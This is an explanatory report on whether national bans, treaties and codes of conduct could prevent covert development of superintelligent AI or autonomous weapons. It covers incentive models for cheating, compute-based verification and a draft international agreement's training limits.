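# Whether bans and codes of conduct can prevent secret development of dangerous AI

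## What is to be prevented, and by what means

Scientists, campaigners and some legislators want governments to forbid certain kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone builds them. Most proposals concern either weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision, or AI systems that match or surpass people at all kinds of mental work. The most common objection is that a ban binds only those who obey it, so the technology would still be built, but by the least scrupulous of those able to build it.

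Two bills from September 2026 are concrete targets for the objection. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In London, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. The British government will not support it, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), and bills from individual members of Parliament very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

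### The objection and its early history

The science-fiction author Vernor Vinge (1993) argued in *Technological Singularity* that progress towards machines cleverer than people would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He wrote that each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that forbidding such things "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

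The best-known early call for a ban came seven years later from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous forms of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. Joy thought these technologies would need no large facilities and none of the rare materials or closely guarded information that nuclear weapons had needed, so small groups could do enormous harm with knowledge alone.

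That reasoning makes a ban more urgent but harder to enforce, as Joy recognized. Joy calls verification (gathering and judging evidence that a party is keeping to the rules) a difficult problem "but not an unsolvable one". In Joy's account, the difficulty depends on how hard it is to tell forbidden activity from legitimate activity. Military and civilian nuclear work had been fairly easy to separate in 1945, and radioactivity revealed bomb tests. The newer fields were commercial from the start, so inspectors would have to look inside private companies and computer networks as well as laboratories, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt a code of ethics like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues who broke the rules.

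The philosopher Max More replied in May 2000 in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), putting the chance of worldwide relinquishment at "practically zero". He pointed out that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. He argued that relinquishment by only some countries would be worse than none, since it would disarm responsible people and leave the capability with everyone else. That October, the inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly argued in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) that giving up whole fields would only drive them underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners" would hold a monopoly on the expertise. But the essay endorses "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a professional rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the wild, and says that Kurzweil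 and Joy disagree about how broad a ban should be.

Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who were building an open-source AI system themselves, argue in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) that a ban would fail both before and after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that makes human-level AI look plainly feasible to politicians and the public. Before that moment, ordinary AI is already making money, nobody can draw a firm line between it and the early stages of the dangerous kind, and a country that slowed down would only encourage its rivals to speed up. Afterward, the benefits would be so obvious that some countries would press on even if others banned the work, and diplomacy would move too slowly to catch up. A country that broke an agreement would also be hard to catch, because AI research leaves nothing like the physical traces of a nuclear test.

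By that definition the Sputnik moment has probably passed, because legislators in two countries are now drafting prohibitions. The "after" half of the dilemma is therefore the one that matters. Goertzel and Pitt allow one exception to it: if progress stalled after the breakthrough, states might have time to build a treaty system. Their claim that monitoring would be "next to impossible" also dates from before AI developers began filling warehouses with specialised chips, which give inspectors more to look for.

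Today the objection usually names China. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, replied that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does" (ITIF, 2026). This may well be true, but it is a different objection from the one about secrecy. A country that never accepted a ban has no need to hide its work, so the remedies are diplomacy and trade restrictions rather than inspections. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as Sanders and Casar summarize it, would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. Covert development means building a system while hiding the work from those entitled to know about it, whether other states, a regulator or the public. It becomes the central problem once the important countries have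 reached an agreement.

### Two targets and three means

A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have discussed limits on such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

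AGI and superintelligence differ in degree. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 2026), Lord Tarassenko recommended a scale from the AI company Google DeepMind that runs from level 1, the ability of an unskilled person, to level 5, which outperforms every human. Drafters of a law can set its threshold anywhere on such a scale. The American bill defines "superintelligence" as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which includes AGI as this report uses the term.

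Those who want to prevent either have three kinds of instrument: prohibitions, codes of conduct and technical controls. A prohibition is a binding national or international rule against developing, possessing or using something. Sanders and Casar propose punishing violations with up to 20 years in prison and, for companies, what they call the "corporate death penalty". A code of conduct is a voluntary statement of what a profession, company or state will and will not do, with no legal penalties of its own. Examples are Joy's oath for scientists and Anthropic's 2023 promise, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they advanced faster than the company's safeguards. A technical control is a physical or software measure that limits or records what hardware can do. Kurzweil described an early design in which tiny self-copying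 machines would each have to fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server, so that a stray machine could not multiply. The equivalents for AI include chips that report their location or run only approved software.

The three can support or interfere with one another. For instance, a company might defend itself in court by arguing that it had followed its industry's code. The British bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, rules out that defence for anyone who deliberately works towards superintelligence.

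A prohibition also has to specify which act it forbids. A ban on use leaves research and manufacture lawful, and a breach happens in the outside world, where somebody may notice it. A ban on possession requires inspectors to look for finished objects, which can be hard when the object is a computer file. Only a ban on development requires them to find work before it has produced a finished object.

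Both bills attempt the hardest task, preventing development. The American one would forbid anyone to "develop or deploy" superintelligence. ControlAI's draft would create three offences, each punishable by up to life imprisonment: developing superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, deploying or operating it, and trying to automate AI research. The reason for banning development as well as use is clearest in Vinge, who argued that people could not reliably confine a mind much faster than their own. If that is right, a ban on use alone would take effect too late. The same reasoning has less force for autonomous weapons. A prototype harms nobody until an army fields it, so a ban on use alone would be worth having, though a hidden arsenal would make it fragile.

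### Who might build in secret

The word "cheat" covers very different developers, whom Scher (2026) sorts into three groups in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a draft treaty to halt superintelligence.

The most formidable kind of secret development is a state programme like the Manhattan Project. It may have hidden data centres and professional security, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Domestic law does little to stop it. ControlAI's bill "binds the Crown", meaning that it applies to the British government too. But a government secretly breaking its own law is unlikely to have its police investigate, so other states have to detect the programme.

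An established AI company working in secret is a different problem, because regulators already know where it is, who works there and roughly what equipment it owns. Scher also expects such firms to be generally law-abiding. They can still hide the purpose of their work, so inspectors need access to their buildings and a way to tell permitted computing from forbidden computing, but have less need for spies.

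The third category is small groups and lone researchers, perhaps academics who reject the ban on principle. There could be many, and nobody has a list of them, but they have little money and few chips. Scher thinks they would progress slowly, or through some quite new approach to AI, "if at all". Joy feared these people most in 2000, but they look like the weakest of the three categories at building AI with today's methods. The categories can also merge, since a government could take over a company's staff and machines, combining a state's secrecy with a leading laboratory's skill.

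### Why computing power matters

Joy expected dangerous AI to need no large facilities. So far, the most capable systems have needed them, and much of the hope for verification depends on this.

Developers train a modern AI system by running a vast number of arithmetic operations over a body of data, adjusting the system's internal numbers a little at each step. This process is called a training run, and compute is the processing power used to train or run the system. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Because chips differ in performance, analysts measure hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the performance of a single H100, an AI chip that the American firm Nvidia introduced in 2022.

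An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at its peak, though a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. It draws up to 700 watts, or about a kilowatt with its share of the servers and cooling. So 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, as much as several thousand homes, and in 100 days they could complete a training run of roughly 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An installation this large needs a building, a substantial power connection and chips that somebody has to make and sell. Many proposals therefore set a compute threshold, an amount above which an activity is forbidden, licensed or monitored.

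Small-scale research is harder to detect. Scher cites Barnett's analysis of the improved methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Developers had worked out around half of those methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP. At the 40 per cent rate, eight H100s can perform that much computation in under four days. This is more hardware than most people own, but Scher calls it "effectively undetectable" and knows of no technique that could reliably find every such cluster.

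Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important prove useful only at scale. A few people with eight chips therefore could not necessarily build superintelligence. A secret project that wanted to reach the frontier would eventually need equipment that is easier to spot, though it is uncertain how soon. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given result, which is why Scher's draft treaty would restrict research as well as chips.

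### Stopping secret work, and reducing it

Much of the disagreement over bans comes from confusing whether a ban would stop all secret work with whether it would make such work rarer, slower or smaller than it would be without one. A single successful violator would show that the ban had not stopped all secret work, but the ban might still have reduced or slowed it.

The Lords debate shows how easily people talk past each other about a ban. Lord Tarassenko, after conversations with colleagues at two British AI institutes, concluded that a moratorium "would be unenforceable". Lord Strasburger, who wanted one, agreed that it would be hard to negotiate and "even harder to enforce", but called it the only hope. They largely agreed about enforcement but disagreed about whether an imperfectly enforced ban is worth having.

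Critics have a serious argument that a ban which some countries systematically violate could be riskier than no ban. Goertzel and Pitt concede that such a ban would slow AGI down "somewhat", but they think the work would move to "rogue nations" and the first AGI might come from people with less interest in ethics. More's fear of disarming the responsible is the same point. The objection doesn't require bans to have no effect, only that the delay be too small to make up for the change in who develops AGI first.

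That delay is therefore worth estimating, but almost nobody has tried. Scher offers an informal guess that making frontier AI research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, as researchers avoided prison and disgrace and investors withdrew. If progress were proportional to effort, a cut to 10 per cent would turn five years of work into fifty. There are good reasons not to rely on this estimate. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. It also describes total effort, and if most of the remaining effort were in one well-funded state programme, whose staff would have no reason to fear their own country's courts, that programme might slow down very little. AI systems also already do part of the work of AI research, and once they do most of it, deterring human researchers will matter less.

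How much a reduction helps depends on the target. For autonomous weapons, it could be most of what anyone wants, since a few illicit prototypes are far less dangerous than mass production. For superintelligence, those who believe that a single uncontrolled system could be catastrophic need a nearly complete stop, at least for a time. Proposals differ on how long. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes a statement in which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and others call for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific agreement that the work can proceed safely, along with strong public support. A ban of that kind has to hold back the fastest secret project only until the safety research is done, whereas a permanent one, such as Sanders and Casar propose, has to keep working against every later generation of chips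 and methods.

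## Why a developer would break a ban in secret

Building an advanced AI system in secret is harder than building one openly, because the developer has to recruit staff and buy equipment without attracting attention. Discovery may also bring penalties, so anyone who tries it needs a strong motive. The motives usually suggested are military advantage, profit, prestige, fear that a rival is already cheating, and the belief that the technology is safest under one's own control.

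### The motives

Military advantage is probably a state's strongest reason to break a ban in secret. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, lists gains in intelligence collection, autonomous systems, cyber operations, strategic planning and logistics, and expects the temptation to defect from a treaty to grow as AI becomes more decisive in war. Goldstein and Salib, who consider a race for AI supremacy misguided, write in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the winner might gain unassailable dominance and that second place could mean annihilation if war broke out. Secrecy is a fairly small disadvantage for a military programme, because an intelligence agency can use a system without telling anyone that it exists.

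Profit is a weaker motive for breaking a ban in secret. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide, but most of that money would come from customers, and a company cannot advertise a forbidden product. It could use the system privately, for instance to trade shares, but it would earn less. Commercial interests may do more damage to a ban by lobbying openly for its repeal than by cheating on it. Koonin points out that oncologists, farmers, software developers and teachers all stand to gain from better AI, and concludes that governments probably could not sustain restraint against them.

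Prestige is the motive least compatible with secrecy. A government might hope to gain it by unveiling a finished system, but it would get no recognition until then. Individual scientists who want recognition have to publish, and Scher suggests that some people who carried on illegally would post their findings online or organise events, so their violations would not be secret.

Fear of a rival can lead a developer to break a ban in secret even if it doesn't want the technology. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Some Soviet scientists who worked on banned biological weapons later said that they had believed the Americans were doing it too. A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls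 it the "suicide region" when both governments know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other's success even more.

The last motive, which appeals to conscientious people, is the belief that if somebody is going to build the system anyway, it is better for a careful developer to build it first. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Koonin similarly argues that American and allied laboratories, which have democratic norms and some obligation to be transparent, are preferable at the frontier to developers who answer to nobody. Koonin uses this as an argument against a ban, but a developer could equally use it as an excuse for breaking one. People with this motive are also hard to deter, since they may accept a high risk of prison if they think they are saving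 the world.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard account of how competition makes developers reckless. In its mathematical model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

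The winner's AI works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

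In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. It also loses ε/n, because it has a 1/n chance of winning and then facing the extra risk ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), which falls to zero once µ reaches en.

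When µ = 2, differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as abandoning every precaution. Two teams that are bitter enemies (e = 1) then take full precautions, and there is no risk of disaster. With five such teams, the risk is 60 per cent, and halving their enmity reduces it to 20 per cent.

The model's most surprising result is that information about capability increases the risk. If each of the two enemies learns only its own capability, the risk rises from zero to 33 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If they also learn each other's, it rises to 42 per cent, because a leader who sees a rival close behind skimps on safety to stay ahead. When enmity is low and capability matters little, the risk can be higher when teams know only their own capability than when they know both.

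Inspections that reveal how advanced each side is, as well as whether it is obeying the rules, could therefore make the race more dangerous if the agreement later collapsed. But a ban that most developers obey leaves fewer teams in the race, which lowers the risk in most versions of the model.

But nobody in the model can decide to stay out of the race, so it explains why developers skimp on safety better than it explains why they would break a ban. It also treats a disaster as no worse than a hated rival winning. Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND object that it leaves out the incentives behind each side's decision to invest. In their own model, two countries can each develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate and neglect safety. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x, below one half, of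 coming first. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss from the added danger.

A country that accelerates while the other holds back gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average. If first place (A) is worth 100, second place (B) is worth 20 and x is 0.2, the average gain is 24. If the shared cost is below 24, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, even if both would prefer mutual restraint. If the shared cost is above 24, they face a coordination game, in which each would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to.

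Abraham and colleagues also find that, in a race lasting many rounds, restraint is easier to sustain when ordinary AI brings good returns in the meantime. This favours bans that leave existing products alone. Scher and colleagues drafted such an agreement, which would let people keep using today's AI while halting work on anything much more capable.

### When cheating pays

Neither model includes inspectors or penalties. A simple condition can add them. If complying with the ban is worth zero to a developer, cheating pays when

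(1 − q)[(1 − r)V − rD] − qL − c > 0

Here q is the chance that somebody catches the project in time to stop it, and r is the chance that a finished system harms its builder. V is the value of the prize, D is the size of the harm, L is the penalty, and c is the cost of the secret project. The square bracket gives the average value of a finished system to its builder. The developer receives that value if nobody stops the project, suffers the penalty L if somebody does, and pays c either way.

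Let V = 100, L = 50 and c = 5. If the system cannot harm its builder (r = 0), the condition becomes 95 − 150q > 0, so cheating is worthwhile when q is below 63 per cent. If r = 0.2 and D = 200, a finished system is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40, and cheating is worthwhile only when q is below 39 per cent.

Fear of a rival makes cheating more attractive. Suppose that complying carries an expected loss of 20, because the rival may be cheating, and that the developer's own secret project would remove this loss. Cheating is then worthwhile if its expected payoff is above −20, rather than above zero.

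| Developer's beliefs | Cheating pays while q is below |
|---|---|
| No danger to the builder | 63% |
| 5% chance of harm (D = 200) | 59% |
| 20% chance of harm (D = 200) | 39% |
| No danger, but an expected loss of 20 from complying | 77% |
| 20% chance of harm, and an expected loss of 20 from complying | 61% |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for AI, but in this example a moderate fear of the rival almost cancels the deterrent effect of a one-in-five chance of disaster. The 77 per cent figure also depends on the generous assumption that starting a project removes the loss even if inspectors later stop it, perhaps because the investigation would expose the rival too. If only a finished system gives protection, the figure is 68 per cent.

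A ban therefore doesn't need perfect inspectors, but how good they must be depends heavily on the size of the prize. If V is 1,000 and everything else in the first case stays the same, cheating is worthwhile until q reaches 95 per cent. This supports the sceptics' best argument about superintelligence, that a government that expects to dominate the world may not care much about sanctions. The prize is smaller for autonomous weapons. If V is 20 and there is no danger to the builder, a 21 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating no longer worthwhile.

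The value of the prize also depends on how far ahead the cheat would get. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines controls built into AI chips, treats this as the main test of an agreement's stability. By this test, the best agreement gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning. If both sides could restart quickly, an open defector would gain little. A secret defector keeps its head start until somebody notices, so in the definition of q, catching the cheat in time matters as much as catching it at all.

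### Does the danger remove the incentive?

Many advocates of a ban think this calculation makes cheating look better than it is, because the prize does not exist. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, argues that going fast is not clearly good "even selfishly". Developers are obviously racing, but they may be competing skillfully at something that won't bring them the rewards they want.

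*Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the argument most bluntly. It calls AI development "a race to suicide" and argues that no government that understood this would want to cheat, any more than North Korea wants to start a nuclear war it would not survive.

This amounts to claiming that r is close to 1, but a much lower r can still remove the incentive. If we ignore inspectors, penalties and costs, building in secret is worthwhile only if r is below V/(V + D). When the harm is twice the size of the prize, that limit is one in three. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, derives the same kind of threshold and gives the example of a harm nine times the prize, which puts the limit at 10 per cent. Above the limit, the race becomes a stag hunt, the coordination game in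 which each side is happy to hold back if it is sure that the other will. The post notes that Musk and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more.

But that assurance is hard to obtain. The post quotes a critic, Hunter Ash, who says that if the other side builds a well-behaved superintelligence in secret and switches it on, the side that kept its promise has already lost. A shared danger also deters a developer less when it expects somebody else to create the danger anyway, because staying out wouldn't make the developer safe.

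In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model how large this effect could be. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. In their model, a state either pauses or races, and a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent risk of losing control. They measure the harm from losing control relative to the value of winning safely.

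Their formulas give two thresholds for a pair of equally capable states when the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable. If its rival pauses, a state also prefers to pause once it considers loss of control at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If its rival races, it prefers to pause only once it considers loss of control at least 8.9 times as bad. Between these thresholds, each state's choice depends on whether it believes the other is pausing or racing.

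The weaker side is harder to persuade to pause. A state far behind the leader will join only if it thinks loss of control is about 4.2 times as bad as winning is good, because it would probably lose in a mutual pause anyway. Roussel and colleagues use "subversion" for the case where the leader stops and the laggard tries to overtake. They probably overstate the temptation for very weak states, since their model has no penalties and racing costs nothing. In practice, even a country with a tiny chance of success would have to pay for the chips.

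Root (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the simplest version of the model, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, but adding the risk of a catastrophe can create conditions for cooperation.

All of this depends on how dangerous developers believe the AI to be, whatever the true danger. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that perceptions drive decisions, yet the two states in their model share a single estimate of the danger, while real developers disagree about it. They cite surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Roughly half or more therefore saw a smaller chance, and many of them would have the skills to work on a secret project.

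If Anyone Builds It concedes that a government that expected a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try. In the example above, a 5 per cent chance of harm lowers the threshold for cheating only from 63 to 59 per cent. The supplement argues that the evidence doesn't support such odds, and that a coalition of frightened great powers could threaten anyone who disagreed. The second argument relies on detection and punishment, like any other ban, rather than on the incentive to cheat being illusory.

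Persuasion could still prevent much secret development. If most governments come to think the danger is high, fewer will want to cheat and more will help look for cheats. But persuasion works least well on the people who matter most, those still willing to build in secret, because they will tend to be the ones who take the danger least seriously.

### The sceptics' case

Koonin argues from the record of international agreements, which he summarises as "nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not." The Kyoto and Paris climate agreements imposed immediate costs for distant and widely shared benefits, and emissions kept rising. Restraint on AI would require a greater sacrifice, because a country that kept its word while an adversary did not would give up military strength as well as money.

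Koonin adds that the burden would be unequal. Others could see whether a democracy with independent courts and open research was complying, but in an authoritarian state compliance would be "voluntary and unverifiable". Suppose, in the condition above, that the prize is the same for both countries and neither fears harm from the system, so that each cheats if q is below 63 per cent. If a secret project has an 80 per cent chance of being discovered in the democracy and a 40 per cent chance in the authoritarian state, only the authoritarian state cheats.

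This is a serious argument, though openness has limits, as when the United States hid the Manhattan Project from its own public. Koonin's reasoning also works best for AI that is powerful but controllable. He counts the military gains from a more capable system without subtracting any risk that the system harms its owner, which is what advocates of a ban care about most. He does think narrow agreements might work to ban weapons that kill without real human control, the use of AI to design germ or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on the systems that command nuclear forces, since the harm could be severe and the beneficial uses are few. Koonin also notes that the historian Niall Ferguson, in a separate paper for the same institution, draws on nuclear history to recommend a détente between the United States and China built on AI arms control.

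In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written in July for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say that China favours AI arms control for two reasons. The first is that it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would enforce the treaty in the United States while the Chinese Communist Party ignored it. The second is that it is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down.

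Their evidence for the first claim is indirect: China's conduct under trade agreements, German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles, and Soviet violations of nuclear treaties. These are reasons for suspicion, but they don't show what Beijing would do under a treaty on superintelligence, where a country that cheated successfully might endanger itself. They acknowledge that other countries knew about Germany's violations and did nothing, so what was missing in that case was the penalty, L.

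The second claim has some support in the model of Roussel and colleagues, where the laggard is most tempted to cheat. The claim is much weaker if neither side cheats, because a treaty that froze both sides would keep China behind. It therefore depends on whether a secret programme could escape detection.

Dodge and Hochberg think that inspectors could not prevent this, because computing hours, model files and engineering talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this passage.) They would rather use export controls to deny China chips, software, cloud computing and skilled workers. But export controls also fail unless somebody knows where the chips are, and Dodge and Hochberg describe the present controls as leaky. If their policy is feasible, at least some of the tracking that a treaty needs is feasible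 too.

### Deterring the staff

Governments and companies need people to build AI systems. A government or company might gain world dominance from a secret project, but a researcher working on it would receive only a salary and would personally serve any prison sentence. This is the best argument for Scher's speculative guess that criminalisation would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level.

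Scher does not base the figure on data or a model. The draft treaty behind it requires each country to prohibit and prevent the forbidden research but does not specify the punishment, even though the size of the effect would depend on it.

Even if the guess is right, the remaining effort could be significant. Scher thinks perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. If effort were proportional to headcount, cutting it to between 1 and 10 per cent would leave 200 to 2,000 people out of 20,000. They would probably achieve little if they were scattered, but a government that gathered them in one place could staff a serious laboratory.

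## Defining what is banned

The threat of prison can deter researchers only if they know which work is a crime, and inspectors need the same knowledge to recognise it. Suppose inspectors discover an unregistered hall containing 2,000 AI chips. If the law forbids systems that could cause human extinction, they cannot tell from the chips whether the finished system would break it. If the law forbids unregistered clusters of more than 1,000 chips, they only have to count the chips. If it forbids research into better training methods, they have to find out what the staff were working on.

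A law can therefore define the forbidden thing by its outcome, by a measurable stand-in such as compute, or by activity.

### Outcomes

An outcome definition describes the harm people want to avoid. Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, objects that a ban on whatever leads to human extinction would take effect only once nobody was left to enforce it. Hernandez, who has worked as a lawyer for multinational technology companies, wants the law to forbid precursors to the harm instead. Developers who broke this law would face strict liability, meaning they would be liable whatever they had intended.

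Laws against reckless endangerment already punish people for harm that could have happened but didn't, so a law could also ban building AI that "could cause extinction". But it would be hard to prove that a particular system met that definition, because AI researchers looking at the same technology disagree widely about the danger. A developer accused of building such a system would have no trouble finding experts to testify that it was harmless.

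Hernandez's model is nuclear arms control, which uses figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The comparison is a little loose, because none of these figures is a treaty limit on what a country may own. The first two are amounts that nuclear inspectors try not to lose track of because somebody might make a bomb from them, and the missile figures come from voluntary export guidelines. Scher and colleagues cite a better example, the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But Hernandez is right that a number gives inspectors something to check.

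For AI, Hernandez suggests forbidding particular capabilities. The examples, which are not formal proposals, include an AI's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's capabilities before its developer trains it. A test can therefore find a banned capability only after training, even when the developer cooperates, and a secret developer won't submit a system for testing. The American bill has the same weakness, because inspectors would need a working system to find out whether it could "match or exceed" human performance.

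In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), the blogger TsviBT asked which problems with an AGI ban are fatal, and noted that courts use fuzzy definitions all the time. Hernandez replies that society can absorb the mistakes such definitions ordinarily cause, such as a court confusing murder with manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AGI. Hernandez also expected a ban to be a product-safety law like the European Union's AI Act, with fines that companies could treat as a business expense. Under the two bills of September 2026, violators could instead go to prison, so the bills would address the objection about fines if they passed.

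Readers of Hernandez's post suggested ways to manage without a precise line. One, who works in Tokyo, said that Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps its lines vague and punishes companies that follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. This discourages companies from going right up to the line. It might work well on an AI company that regulators already watch, but it does little about a project they don't know exists. Hernandez also worried that companies would move their most dangerous work to countries with looser rules. Another reader suggested starting with a definition that is certainly too broad and narrowing it as scientists learn what is dangerous.

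A more radical suggestion was to treat every AI system as AGI unless its owner can show that it cannot become dangerous, for instance because its training data contained only protein structures. A critic objected that by this logic a glass of tap water is a nuclear weapon until somebody proves otherwise. The reply was that simple rules can quickly clear most harmless things. For example, nothing that was built to a 1925 design or weighs less than a kilogram is a nuclear weapon. This approach is the most useful one against secret development because inspectors who found an undeclared system would not have to prove that it was dangerous.

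### Stand-ins and activities

A ban can target a stand-in, usually compute, that is harmless in itself but tends to accompany the danger and is easier to measure. Hernandez calls compute limits blunt and expects company lawyers to find ways around them, but inspectors can at least apply them before a system exists.

AI companies have recently discussed another stand-in, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company commit not to pass certain levels of loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He likes loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage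 in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Developers also calculate loss themselves, on their own machines. A limit on loss might help companies that want to slow down together, but outsiders can't work out a model's loss from satellite photographs or electricity bills.

An activity definition forbids a kind of work, such as trying to automate AI research, which the British bill would make a crime. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a milder version for companies that agree to slow down. Each company would log all use of its chips and disclose what share goes to capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. In the paper's example, a slowdown reduces that share from 66 to 20 per cent.

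A ban on capabilities research comes closer to what people are worried about than a compute limit does, but somebody has to decide what counts. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so it could be classed as either safety or capabilities research. Also, a company's log covers only the chips it discloses.

### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, published in November 2025, combines all three approaches. It defines superintelligence by outcome, as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would never have to apply that test, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

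The proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would first have to report it, with all its code and data, to a new international technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

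A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many were probably available for anyone to download. No treaty could recall the downloaded copies, but this limit is meant to stop people from improving them very much.

The draft also restricts where chips can be. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be at a declared site, a facility whose owner has reported its existence and purpose to the technical body. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. After that they would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger centre and use them remotely.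 Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them.

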